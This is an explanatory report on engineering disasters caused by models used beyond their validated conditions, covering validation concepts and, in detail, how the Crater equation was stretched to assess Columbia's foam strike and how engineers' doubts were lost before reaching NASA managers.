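# Engineering disasters caused by models used outside the conditions they were validated for

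## What it means to validate a model, and where its validity ends

Engineers use models to predict how a structure, vehicle or machine will behave before anyone builds it or puts it under load. A model is any equation, computer program, scale experiment or rule that stands in for the real system. Before relying on a model, engineers compare its output with tests or past experience over some range of conditions. Several well-documented disasters and costly failures followed when engineers trusted a model outside that range. This report covers the Tacoma Narrows bridge (1940), the Sleipner A oil platform (1991), the Ariane 501 rocket (1996), the X-43A research aircraft (2001), the space shuttle Columbia (2003), the Nicoll Highway excavation in Singapore (2004) and the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant (2011). A falling ball can illustrate the few terms used to discuss all of them.

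### Calibration, verification and validation

The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) asks how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 m if the only tower available is 60 m high. The schoolbook model ignores air resistance and assumes that gravity accelerates the ball at a constant rate g, so the time to fall from a height h is t = √(2h/g). For the exercise, the Council treats g as unknown, somewhere between 8 and 12 metres per second squared, so the predicted time for 100 m ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 seconds.

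*Calibration* means setting a model's constants so that its output fits measured data. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) also calls it "tuning". Here the experimenters drop the ball from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 m, time each fall with a random error of about 0.1 seconds, and keep the values of g that fit. With g at 9.8, the model gives 4.5 seconds for the 100 m drop. A good fit to the five test drops is weak evidence for the model, because the experimenters chose g to produce that fit.

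*Verification* means checking mathematically whether the computer program solves the model's equations correctly. For the falling ball, anyone can compare the program's output with the exact formula. Most engineering models use equations that have no exact solution and that a program can only solve approximately, so engineers have to estimate the error separately for each quantity they care about. Verification doesn't show whether the equations describe the world well.

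*Validation* deals with that last possibility by checking the model's predictions against measurements of the real thing, for a stated use. In the Council's example, the experimenters hold back one height, 60 m, predict the fall time (about 3.5 seconds) and then measure it. The two agree closely. Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, put verification before validation because two errors can cancel. A programming mistake and a wrong constant may together produce the right time at 60 m, making the model look validated when it isn't.

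*NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, explains that validating a model yields a degree of agreement, whereas software engineers validate a product by showing that it does its job, which yields a yes or a no. The degree of agreement applies to one particular quantity. A model may predict the average stress in a metal part accurately but the peak stress poorly, and the part breaks where the stress peaks. *Model Validation and Prediction*, the Council's chapter on the subject from the National Academies Press, therefore concludes that "a simple declaration that a model is 'validated' cannot be justified." A proper statement names the quantity, the accuracy and the conditions.

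### A range in several variables at once

Those conditions make up the model's *domain of validity*, the range over which validation gives reason to trust it. Using a model outside that range is *extrapolation*. With one bowling ball, the domain looks like a line segment from 10 to 60 m, but it becomes more complicated when the experimenters use other balls.

In the chapter's extended example, the modellers also drop a basketball and a baseball. The gravity-only model gets the fall times wrong for both, so they add air resistance, which depends on the ball's radius and density and on a friction coefficient calibrated from the drops. They then ask how long a softball will take to fall 100 m. On a chart of radius against density, the softball lies inside the triangle formed by the three tested balls. The 100 m drop, however, is well outside the tested range, since nobody has dropped anything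 from above 60 m. Smoothness also affects air resistance, but the model has no separate input for it, so the chart cannot show whether the softball's surface is within the tested range. A golf ball lies outside the triangle on radius and density alone.

The size of the domain depends partly on who draws it. The National Academies Press chapter describes a cautious version (the three tested balls, between 10 and 60 m) and a liberal one (any ball inside the triangle). It leaves the choice to expert judgement because nobody has a general method for measuring how close an untested case must be to the tested ones. According to *validation domain*, a reference page from NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, analysts assume that inside the boundary the error at an untested point resembles the error at the tested points around it. Outside the boundary, they have no surrounding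 test results to base that assumption on.

For a bridge or a spacecraft, there may be dozens of variables, including size, speed, material, temperature and geometry. As a rough illustration, suppose the tests cover 90% of the cases that will arise on each of twenty independent variables. Only about 12% of new cases (0.9 to the twentieth power) will fall inside the tested range on all twenty. The typical new case will be inside on eighteen and outside on two. An engineer who checks each variable will be reassured by almost all of them, but the risk lies in the one or two that are outside the tested range.

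### Two laws that the tests cannot separate

It is unsafe to assume that a model which has done well in tests will go wrong only gradually beyond them, as simple arithmetic shows. For example, the drag y on a ball sinking through a thick liquid at speed x, both in convenient units, might be modelled as y = x or as y = 0.9x + 0.1x².

| x | y = x | y = 0.9x + 0.1x² | Second law relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|
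| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 5% lower |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | equal |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.575 | 5% higher |
| 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 10% higher |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 40% higher |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 90% higher |

Between x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, the two laws never differ by more than 5%. If the measurements scatter by 5%, a handful of tests in that range will fit either law, and an engineer can reasonably use the simpler one there. But at x = 10, one law gives 10 and the other gives 19.

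More testing inside the range helps somewhat. If the scatter is random, sixteen repeats at x = 1.5 would cut the uncertainty of the average to a little over 1%, enough to reveal the 5% gap. If every reading is off in the same direction, as with a stopwatch that runs slow, repetition doesn't reduce that error. No number of repeats below 1.5 would reveal an effect that only sets in at x = 3.

Real falling balls do the same thing. With a drag coefficient of 0.5, a basketball takes about 1.48 seconds to fall 10 m, against 1.43 seconds without air. A timing error of 0.1 seconds would probably hide the difference. From 60 m, the times are about 4.3 and 3.5 seconds, a difference that is easy to detect even with that error. Dowding's *Statistical validation of engineering and scientific models* works through a similar but more realistic problem, in which a linear equation represents the behaviour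 of a nonlinear one.

### Margin, safety factors and conservatism

Engineers know that their models are imperfect, so they design for more than the predicted load. The *margin* is the difference between the load they expect and the load that causes failure. The *safety factor* is the failure load divided by the expected load. If the model predicts a load of 10 tonnes and the engineer builds the part to carry 15, the margin is 5 tonnes and the safety factor is 1.5.

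Suppose the 10 tonnes came from the law y = x at x = 10, but the other law was true. The real load is 19 tonnes, and a part built to hold only 10 breaks. With a safety factor of 2, the part would have held 20 tonnes, leaving a margin of 1 tonne instead of the 10 on paper. So a safety factor can cover an extrapolation error, but only if the error happens to be smaller than the allowance, which usually comes from experience with earlier designs. *Factors of safety* (2025), an essay on an engineer's blog, explains that years without a failure are a good argument for keeping the factor as it is, but also lead people to think that the old designs were wasteful and the factor could be reduced.

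Nineteenth-century railway engineers gradually took one type of bridge, made of cast-iron girders braced with wrought iron, beyond the conditions it had been proven in. The type had given reliable service since about 1830, so, according to an article in American Scientist, they used it for longer and longer spans with lower and lower factors of safety. The Dee bridge was the longest of the type yet built when one of its girders fractured and five people died. The type's good record came from shorter bridges with larger safety margins.

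A model is *conservative* if it errs on the safe side, for instance by predicting more damage than occurs. Engineers like conservative models because an error in that direction wastes money rather than endangering lives. But a model that is conservative in one range may not be in another, as the two laws show. Suppose y is again a load and the second law is the true one. An engineer who tests only between x = 0.5 and x = 1 will find that the simple law y = x never understates the load and overstates it by up to about 5%, so it is conservative in those tests. Past x = 1 the error changes sign, and at x = 10 the model understates the load by nearly half. Someone who assumes at x = 10 that the true load must be lower than the model predicts is relying on a finding established only between x = 0.5 and x = 1.

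Which direction of error is safe also depends on how the model is used. The gravity-only model predicts that the basketball will land earlier than it does. Someone who relies on that prediction to get out of the way will move in time, but someone who uses it to decide when to walk back in could be hit.

### Four ways to leave the domain

The most obvious way to leave the validated conditions is to use a larger or different input, such as applying the same equation to the same ball dropped from 100 m when the tests stopped at 60 m. The natural remedy is to test closer to the new value. The National Research Council suggests comparing the benefit of adding a 70 m tower with that of better timing.

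A physical effect that the model omits is harder to catch, because checking the inputs won't reveal it. The National Academies Press chapter warns of phenomena that have little effect in the calibration and validation tests but a large effect in the prediction. Air resistance on a basketball is a mild example. *Factors of safety* gives a more serious one, the brittle fracture of the Liberty ships, which American yards built to carry cargo in the Second World War. An omitted effect often becomes important as an input grows. A ball dropped from higher up, for example, falls faster and meets more drag. More data can address the larger input, but the omitted effect requires a different equation.

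Sometimes the equation and the inputs stay the same but the system changes. Someone might replace the leather basketball with a rubber one of equal size and weight and keep using the old results. The inputs are the same as before, so a check against their tested ranges would pass. Some reliance on old evidence is unavoidable because, as Hills points out in *Relation of validation experiments to applications*, engineers in the design phase must often predict a system's behaviour before a prototype exists. They go wrong when they treat tests of the old system as if they had been done on the new one.

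The last kind of departure is a set of scenarios that is too narrow. All the test drops start from rest in still air. The model may be accurate for every such drop, and the analysts may have calculated dozens of them, but none of those calculations covers a ball thrown downwards or dropped in a gale. Comparing the model with measurements would not have exposed this gap, because nobody thought to run those cases. Finding it takes someone who asks what else could happen and has the standing to add it to the list.

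### When extrapolation is justified

Engineers cannot avoid extrapolating, though sources differ on how often they do it. Oberkampf and colleagues hold that the vast majority of modern design work lies inside the validated domain. They say that work occasionally lies only partly inside it, as with crash predictions for new car structures and the entry of probes into another planet's atmosphere. They place many high-consequence systems entirely outside it, because nobody can run closely related experiments. The National Research Council argues that with many variables, virtually any new problem is an extrapolation. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because it depends on how many variables one counts, and an engineer designing a slightly different pump can reasonably ignore most of them.

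Large extrapolations can also succeed. The George Washington Bridge, completed in 1931 with a main span of 3,500 feet, almost doubled the previous record, according to ASK Magazine (2013), a NASA publication. A rule against leaving the validated domain would have forbidden it. According to the National Academies Press chapter, both extreme positions are flawed. Treating the best available model as a substitute for reality is poor science, though the model may be all that people have when they must decide whether to evacuate a coast. Refusing to use any model until someone proves it accurate sounds rigorous, but can mean doing nothing when action is needed.

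One extrapolation is better than another largely because there is better reason to expect the model to hold. In the ball drops, one can correct the gravity-only model by adding a time proportional to the height, with a constant that depends on the ball's radius and density. The corrected model fits the tested balls far better than gravity alone. But nobody derived the added term from physics, and the corrected model never predicts a constant falling speed, which real balls reach on a long enough drop. The model with air resistance does, which is a reason to trust it further above 60 m. Oberkampf and colleagues doubt that calibration can support a prediction far from the tests, because a constant adjusted to fit may be compensating for something missing from the equation.

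No formula gives the distance from the test data at which a model stops being reliable, as NAFEMS's *Predictions Outside the Validation Domain* acknowledges. It describes engineering programmes that ask experts to record that distance and the risk that remains. The accuracy the decision requires matters as much as the distance. For the softball dropped from 100 m, the National Academies Press chapter notes that if an answer within 2 seconds is good enough, even the crude ranges assumed before any calibration might be sufficient. An answer within a tenth of a second would require test drops from a taller tower.

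## Columbia, 2003: the Crater equation applied to debris hundreds of times larger than tested

The engineers who assessed the damage to the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003 had to extrapolate much further than from a 60 m drop to a 100 m one, and they had only days to do it while seven people were in orbit. About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle's external fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 775 feet per second (about 530 miles per hour).

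Lightweight tiles protected the underside of the wing from the heat of re-entry, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard and brittle composite, protected the front edge. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that the foam broke open one of the front-edge panels. On 1 February, hot air entered through the hole during re-entry and melted the wing's aluminium structure. The shuttle broke up and all seven astronauts died.

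While Columbia was still in orbit, analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, estimated the foam's size from launch video and used a program called Crater to predict the damage to the tiles. Crater predicted that the foam had gone all the way through them. The engineers decided the real damage was less severe.

### An equation for small projectiles

Crater began in 1966 as an equation for the pits that micrometeoroids, tiny grains of rock in space, would make in Apollo spacecraft. Between 1979 and 1985, engineers modified it to predict how deep debris would dig into the shuttle's tiles. They mostly used it on launch days, to judge whether ice falling off the fuel tank could harm the shuttle. Nobody had used it during a flight before. The board's report gives the equation as:

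p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρₚ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (Sₜ^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6))

- p is the depth to which the projectile penetrates the tile.
- L and d are the projectile's length and diameter, and ρₚ is its density.
- V is the part of the projectile's speed directed straight into the surface.
- V* is the value of V needed to break the tile's hard coating.
- Sₜ is the tile's compressive strength and ρₜ is its density.
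- 0.0195 is a constant taken from experiments.

The foam struck at a shallow angle, so V was much lower than its full speed. At 720 feet per second and 13 degrees to the surface, for example, V is 720 × sin 13°, or 162 feet per second.

The diameter d appears twice, once on its own and once in the ratio L/d. If the projectile's proportions, material and speed stay the same, and V* does too, only the lone d changes, so the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter. The widest test cylinders were 3/8 of an inch across, so the equation predicts that a 6-inch cylinder of the same proportions would dig sixteen times as deep.

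The tests gave little reason to trust that prediction. Engineers had dropped ice on tiles in 1978 and fired foam at them in 1979 and 1999, but the largest projectile was 3 cubic inches, slightly bigger than a golf ball. They also fired at single tiles rather than groups of tiles fitted together as on the shuttle. They tested nothing bigger because they did not believe bigger debris could hit the shuttle.

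### Inside the range on speed, outside it on size

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the conditions of the Columbia analysis with those for which engineers had checked Crater:

| Quantity | Range checked | Columbia analysis | Within range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches | no |
| Diameter (d) | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches | no |
| Length divided by diameter (L/d) | 1 to 20 | 3.3 | yes |
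| Foam density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 | yes |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 | yes |
| Tile type | standard tile | standard and a denser type | partly |

The foam's speed, density and proportions were all within the equation's stated limits. Even those limits were somewhat generous. A cylinder 2 inches wide and 2 inches long satisfies the limits on both diameter and length-to-diameter ratio, but its volume is over 6 cubic inches, twice that of the largest test projectile.

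The board's report describes the foam as both 400 and 640 times larger than the 3-cubic-inch test pieces because there were two estimates of its size. One of the estimates Boeing's analysts made from the video was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times the test volume. The board's best estimate was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the test volume. Crater uses diameter rather than volume, and the foam's diameter was only three times the upper limit. But at a given speed and density, the energy of an impact depends on volume, so the larger ratios fairly describe how different this strike was.

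The analysts knew that the debris was far larger than the pieces tested. Boeing's slides of 23 January, *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), give both volumes on the same page, 1,920 cubic inches for the debris and 3 cubic inches for the test pieces.

### Who ran the program

Engineers at Boeing's office in Huntington Beach, California, had run or overseen the previous Crater analyses. The company finished moving that work to Houston in January 2003, the month of the launch, and this mission was the first without the California engineers' direct involvement.

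The Houston engineer who ran Crater had Boeing's certification and formal training but had used the program only twice before. The engineer had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam but did not consult the more experienced staff in California. Spaceflight Now's compilation, *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, includes the finding that the engineer was inexperienced in both using Crater and interpreting its results. Tile experts at Huntington Beach took no active part in checking the interpretation.

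Interpreting Crater's result took much more judgement than running the model, because the foam strike was so far outside the tests. To run it, the engineer only had to enter the foam's dimensions, speed and angle, and the board later called the estimates of these remarkably accurate. The California engineers might have been more cautious in interpreting the result, but they would have had the same small-projectile tests to rely on.

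### Why the engineers discounted the prediction

Parker and colleagues list Crater's results for several places on the wing. The predicted depth of damage was 4.7 inches at one place, where the tile was 2.6 to 2.8 inches thick, and 3.4 inches at another, where the tile was no more than 2 inches thick. It exceeded the tile's thickness at all five places where the calculation used standard tile. Taken literally, these results meant that the foam had exposed the aluminium under the tiles, which the heat of re-entry could burn through.

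The engineers expected less damage than Crater predicted, for two reasons. In the tests with small projectiles, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the projectiles made, and sometimes damage where there was none, so the engineers regarded it as conservative. The equation also left out the bottom layer of each tile, which the manufacturer had made denser and much stronger than the rest. They concluded that the foam would stop at that layer.

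The dense layer was a sound physical reason to expect a shallower hole than Crater predicted, but nobody knew how much shallower because nothing near this size had been fired at a tile. In their slides, the engineers nevertheless treated the layer's survival as settled. For most cases with missing or damaged tiles, the wing temperature calculations assumed that 0.2 to 0.4 inches of tile remained, based on the engineers' judgement rather than Crater's output.

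The argument from the small tests was weaker. Crater's errors in those tests came largely from the coating, which soft foam has trouble breaking, but larger pieces break it more easily. According to the slides, V*, the speed needed to break the coating, was 542 feet per second for a projectile of 0.11 cubic inches and 208 for one of 3 cubic inches. Parker and colleagues put it at only 33 for a piece of 1,920 cubic inches. If that was right, the main cause of Crater's overprediction was almost absent for a piece that large, and the small tests could not show how conservative Crater would be.

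With the slides' other inputs, the equation could predict anything from an untouched tile to a hole right through it, depending on V*, which nobody had measured for foam of this size. Setting V* to zero, as though the coating offered no resistance, reproduces the five predicted depths for standard tile to within 0.1 inches, which supports the engineers' view that the figures were too high. With V* at 33 feet per second, the predicted depth still exceeds the tile's thickness at four of the five places. With V* at 208, the value for the largest test projectile, the equation predicts no damage anywhere, because V was never above 162.

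Crater could be compared with only one real strike of about the right size. An earlier shuttle flight, STS-50, had lost a similar piece of foam and landed with a gouge half an inch deep in one tile. Using V* = 33 and an estimated impact angle of 3.2 degrees, Parker and colleagues calculated a depth of 0.53 inches, so Crater hardly overpredicted the damage. This was weak evidence, because changing the estimated angle by 2 degrees would have tripled the calculated depth. The same calculation for Columbia, with an angle of 10 degrees, gave 3.4 inches.

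### What large pieces of foam do to tiles

Later work showed that the engineers were probably right about the tiles. In the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), James Walker of Southwest Research Institute measured the pressure needed to crush foam and tile, then calculated that foam starts to crush a tile when V reaches 224 feet per second. A larger piece makes a larger crater above that speed, but foam of any size should do little or no damage below it.

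Walker's threshold agreed well with earlier tests on one-inch-wide pieces of foam. Thinner pieces did less damage, probably because they buckled before pressing on the tile with full force. That would explain why V* fell so steeply as the small test projectiles got wider. It also suggests that once the foam is slightly wider than those projectiles, V* levels off at a little over 200 feet per second instead of falling to 33.

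Full-size tests supported this. Investigators fired five large blocks of foam at tiles mounted on a landing gear door, at 717 to 827 feet per second and angles of 5 to 13 degrees. Two shots did no damage and three left small gouges starting at tile edges. *Impact Testing of the Orbiter Thermal Protection System*, a NASA account of the programme, gives the largest block's volume as 30,000 cubic centimetres (about 1,800 cubic inches) and describes none of the damage as critical.

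So Crater did greatly overpredict the damage to the tiles, as the engineers had assumed, but they could not have known this from their evidence, and the safety margin was modest. Walker calculated that if the tile were 20% weaker, the threshold would drop from 224 to 129 feet per second, below the 162 at which the foam might have struck. The video also suggested that the foam was tumbling. At an early estimate of 30 turns per second, its ends would have been moving at an extra 150 feet per second. Investigators later reduced the estimate to 18 turns, which would add about 90. In some orientations, that could still have been enough to damage a tile.

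### A second equation for the wing's front edge

Crater was not designed for the carbon panels on the front edge, so the analysts used a similar equation that engineers had calibrated in 1984 by firing ice at the panel material. The ice cylinders were 0.875 inches wide and 3.75 inches long, with a volume of about 2.3 cubic inches. The work was meant to help designers decide how thick the panels should be to withstand ice, which then seemed the only realistic threat.

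For an impact at 720 feet per second, the equation predicted a depth of 0.23 inches at an angle of 15 degrees and 0.28 inches at 20 degrees. The panels were nominally 0.233 inches thick, so anything steeper than about 15 degrees would go through. A separate analysis of the foam's possible paths produced fifteen possible strikes. Twelve were on tiles and only one was on the front edge, at 21 degrees.

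The equation therefore predicted a hole in that case. The engineers judged that foam would not make one, because it is softer and less dense than ice. They had no tests of foam on the panels to check this judgment. Some of them were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but they did no further analysis of the front edge. The board suggested that this was partly because so few of the possible strikes were on that edge and partly because of a long-standing belief that foam could not hurt the panels. In SpaceRef's transcript of a board briefing, Sally Ride, a former astronaut on the board, says that there was very little discussion of the panels and that attention was clearly on the tiles.

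It was reasonable to expect a piece of foam to do less harm than an equal piece of ice, but investigators put the foam at 1.67 pounds, over twenty times the roughly 0.07 pounds that one of the ice cylinders would have weighed. Lowering the prediction because the debris was foam may also have counted its lightness twice. The slide with these results gives the foam's density as 2.4 pounds per cubic foot. If the analysts entered that figure, the equation already accounted for the foam's lightness, and only its softness could justify lowering the prediction further.

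More seriously, the equation predicted how deep a projectile would dig, but the foam broke the panel by bending it. Walker also modelled this for the panel that failed in the later test. He calculated that the foam pressed on 193 square inches at an average of about 53 pounds per square inch, which would have made a total load of about 10,200 pounds if the panel had stayed still. Because the foam was soft, that pressure was only just enough to start crushing a tile, but over such a large area it added up to a load that could break a panel. A narrow ice cylinder could not load the whole panel in this way, so the 1984 tests had little chance of revealing the danger.

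This also explains how the same foam could do little damage to the tiles but destroy the front edge. A tile starts to crush when the pressure at its surface is high enough, and the size of the foam barely affects that pressure. Whether a panel on the front edge breaks depends on the total load, which varies greatly with the foam's size. The engineers discounted an alarming prediction for each on similar grounds, and were probably right about the tiles but wrong about the panels.

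### The firing tests of 2003

After the accident, many people at NASA still doubted that foam could break a carbon panel. To test this, investigators fired blocks of foam from a gas gun at Southwest Research Institute. Each block weighed 1.67 pounds (0.76 kg) and measured about 19 by 11.5 by 5.5 inches, or 1,200 cubic inches. The investigators used panels that had flown on other shuttles as targets because the material might weaken with age. Spare panels were scarce, and each could be used only once because an impact might leave hidden cracks.

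Investigators first tested panel 6 from the shuttle Discovery. The foam left a crack 5.5 inches (14 cm) long, which probably would not have let in enough hot air to cause serious damage. On 7 July 2003, they fired foam at panel 8 from Atlantis, the position where the wreckage suggested Columbia's wing had failed. The block hit at 777 feet per second (237 m/s) and made a hole about 16 by 17 inches (41 by 43 cm).

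The speeds in the two tests were almost the same, but investigators turned the gun's barrel before the second so that a full edge of the block struck the panel. Warwick reported in Flight International that only a corner had hit the first time. He added that the investigators thought the hole was larger than the one in Columbia's wing, though still within the range that would have let in enough hot air. Because similar shots produced one crack and one large hole, the tests could not show how much damage a typical strike would do. They did show that foam of this size and speed could break a panel open, the possibility the engineers had dismissed. The sensor data and the wreckage independently pointed to the same panel.

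The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for evaluating debris damage to the heat shield before launch, in orbit or after a flight. More general programs that could handle larger projectiles already existed, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them for this work because comparing their results with tests would have taken time, whereas Crater gave an answer quickly. The board recommended that NASA develop and validate physics-based models of impacts by debris from any likely source.

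NASA continued to rely heavily on Crater during the investigation, and one of its working groups wanted to use the firing tests to validate the program. This was one reason the board took a more active part in planning the tests. By January 2005, according to Spaceflight Now, further testing had shown that much smaller foam impacts than engineers had previously thought could cause critical damage. Engineers were still trying to confirm that pieces weighing 0.03 pounds or less, under a fiftieth of the weight of the foam that hit Columbia, were harmless.

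## How warnings about an analysis are lost on the way to the people who decide

The engineers who assessed Columbia's damage told their manager that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces used to test the Crater model. An hour later, the people in charge of the mission agreed that the strike did not endanger the crew. They had not heard about the difference in size, and other doubts had been lost days earlier.

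The engineers belonged to the Debris Assessment Team, which had staff from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran shuttle operations. They reported to Don McCormack, manager of the Mission Evaluation Room, an office that gave engineering support during flights. McCormack reported to the Mission Management Team, which made the decisions under its chair, Linda Ham. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced many of the emails, logs and transcripts that show what each group told the next.

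### Three requests for photographs

NASA's photo analysts noticed the strike on 17 January, the day after launch. No camera had a clear view of the impact, so their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, about getting pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could take. Senior managers were less worried. A log entry from that afternoon, before anyone had started an analysis, gives the toughness of the carbon panels as one reason for "low concern", according to the board's account as reprinted by Spaceflight Now.

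On 21 January, the Debris Assessment Team agreed that it needed pictures too. Rodney Rocha, its NASA co-chair, emailed his engineering managers to ask for them. He warned of "big uncertainties" in the estimated path of the debris and in extrapolating from old heating tests. Without better pictures, he wrote, the answers could range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". The same day, a United Space Alliance manager separately phoned Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle systems integration, to ask about pictures.

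Hale and Austin each contacted the Defense Department. When Ham found out on 22 January, she asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. They said no, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and later said she hadn't known that its members wanted pictures. Rocha had explained in his email that the analysis could not give a reliable answer without them, but that reason was lost before Ham asked her question. His own manager told him only that the shuttle office was not requesting outside help.

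The engineers now believed they had to show a "mandatory" need, a term nobody defined for them. They had to show that the damage was bad to get the pictures they needed to find out how bad it was. Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

According to notes the board obtained, Ham said that even if the pictures showed something, nothing could be done about it, but nobody had checked whether that was true. NASA later studied the question at the board's request and concluded that the shuttle Atlantis might have reached the crew between 10 and 15 February. It called the rescue challenging but feasible, provided that managers had established the damage before 22 January. Page's request on 17 January was therefore probably the best chance of saving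 the crew. The deadline had passed by the time the engineers gave their briefing on 24 January.

### A reassurance sent before the results

The Debris Assessment Team met again on 23 January. Many members still wanted pictures and discussed adding a slide to their presentation to say so, but the engineers themselves left the slide out.

Late that night, flight director Steve Stich emailed Columbia's commander and pilot about the strike, in case a reporter asked them about it. He wrote that experts had reviewed the film and that there was no concern about the panels or the tiles and "absolutely no concern for entry". The team had not yet presented its results, and one of its calculations would not be finished until 26 January. Stich's confidence may have come from the people running the shuttle programme. According to his own timeline, a colleague had told him two days earlier that they were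 not concerned.

At the Mission Management Team's meeting the next morning, the same colleague, Phil Engelauf, said he had made it clear to the crew that there were "no concerns". McCormack summarised the analysis about 25 minutes later.

### The Boeing slide

The engineers briefed McCormack at 7:00 on 24 January. So many colleagues came that some stood in the hallway. The presenters stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they had used Crater on a piece far larger than those in Boeing's database. They also concluded that their analysis, with these limits, did not show a danger to the flight. Engineers who attended thought that managers focused on the conclusion rather than the limits.

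One of the slides had the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Its main points, from top to bottom, were:

| Place on the slide | What the engineers wrote | What it implied for Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The test data indicate conservatism | The damage should be less than Crater predicted |
| First main point | Crater significantly overpredicted penetration of the tile coating | This was true of small pieces of foam |
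| Minor point | Foam can penetrate at sufficient mass and velocity | This piece had far more mass than any in the tests |
| Minor point | Beyond that level, minor variations in energy can cause significant damage | A small error in the estimates could hide a much deeper hole |
| Last lines | The flight condition is "significantly outside of test database": 1,920 cubic inches against 3 | Nobody had checked the title's claim at this size |

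A reader who saw only the title would have been reassured, but the slide's last lines removed most of the support for it. Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in how people present evidence, analysed the slide for this reason, and the board printed his notes. He counted six levels of headings and bullets for eleven short sentences. The engineers had used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect in the tests to damage that would kill everyone aboard. In the line about mass and velocity, they wrote only that "it is possible", so the reader had to work out that "it" meant damage to the tiles. Tufte suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a better title.

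He was right about the order and the wording, but "irrelevance" is too strong. Later work showed that the tests on small pieces were relevant, but in January 2003 nobody knew how to extend their results to a piece this large.

This slide was only about tiles, so a clearer version would also have left out the carbon panels. The team's fatal mistake was judging that foam would not break a panel, and the briefing gave that judgement little attention.

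Tufte blames slide software more generally. He argues that nested bullets and small amounts of text turn serious discussion into something like a sales pitch (as summarised by Harris, 2004, in *Missing the Point*). The board partly agreed, and criticised NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers. According to Tufte, the group that reviewed NASA's return to flight in 2005 also judged slides unsuitable for engineering reports.

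Others blame the people who use slides. Harris quotes Annetta Cheek, a plain-language specialist in the US government, who argues that someone who reads slides aloud is a poor speaker and would do the same with note cards. She was defending the software in general, but the Columbia records give stronger reasons to doubt that slides were the main cause. Managers had formed their view a week before this slide reached them, and McCormack showed no slides when he briefed them. The slide's title also fairly reflected what the engineers had concluded. A well-written paper with the same conclusion might have been received the same way.

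A full report might have improved the analysis. Ralph Roe, one of the managers who saw no need for pictures in January 2003, later ran NASA's new engineering and safety centre. He told Harris that slides are fine for briefings but that technical work needs a full report behind it, because writing at length adds rigour. On the slide, the engineers could put "conservatism" at the top and the two volumes at the bottom without connecting them. In a paragraph, it would have been harder to avoid explaining why a result for 3 cubic inches should hold for 1,920.

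### From forty minutes to three

The engineers had shortened their briefing to fit the schedule, but it still took 40 minutes. At 8:00, McCormack had about three minutes to summarise it for the Mission Management Team. He said that the engineers had used Crater, "their official evaluation tool". He reported that the tiles could be significantly damaged but that the thermal analysis did not indicate a burn-through. He added that one case was unfinished and that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it hit and at what angle.

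The transcript shows that McCormack passed on the doubts about what had hit the wing, although the board wrote that the uncertainties dropped out at this point. He left out the doubts about the model. He did not mention that Crater had predicted damage deeper than the tiles, that the engineers had discounted that prediction, or that the foam was far larger than the test pieces. His listeners could reasonably have thought that a standard tool had produced a reassuring result, when its result was alarming and the reassurance came from the engineers' judgement. McCormack also said, without giving a reason or being asked for one, that he saw no issue if the foam had hit the carbon panels.

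McCormack had said in his summary that they did not see a safety issue "yet in anything that we've looked at". Ham restated this as "no safety of flight, no issue for this mission", dropping both the "yet" and the limit to the cases studied, and McCormack answered "Right." When he said that a whole tile could be missing, she asked whether that would be "a turnaround issue only", meaning a repair between flights, and he agreed again.

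Calvin Schomburg, an engineer whom managers regarded as an expert on the heat shield, then said that he saw no danger to the flight. He knew about tiles but was not an expert on the carbon panels. Ham replied, "We've seen pieces of this size before haven't we?", and nobody asked a technical question. They had seen such pieces on earlier flights, but the engineers' warning was about the size of the pieces in the tests. Crater did not become more reliable because large foam had done little harm on an earlier flight.

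The official minutes, which Ham and a colleague signed, do not mention the strike. Anyone relying on the minutes would not have known there had been an analysis, let alone doubts about it.

Rocha tried to correct one part of this on 26 January. After reviewing the last calculation, he wrote that Ham had probably been given the impression that all the work was finished on the 24th. McCormack told her so the next day, but by then the work was finished, so she heard that the final conclusion was the same. Rocha had also written that there was no safety-of-flight issue, after Boeing's analysts told him they were confident. On the 27th, a manager at Johnson Space Center asked him and several other engineers whether they agreed, and they all said they did. Most of the centre's structural engineers still wanted pictures but had given up asking.

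The engineers gave their superiors a reassuring conclusion along with serious doubts about it, but the doubts were lost on the way to the top. It would therefore be wrong to say that the engineers predicted a disaster and the managers suppressed the prediction.

### Three explanations

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called this kind of loss *uncertainty absorption*, which happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. The recipient cannot check the conclusion and can only decide how far to trust the sender. March and Simon did not consider this misconduct, since no large organisation could function if everyone passed on everything. They expected people to summarise earlier and more heavily when the evidence is complex and the organisation lacks good words for it.

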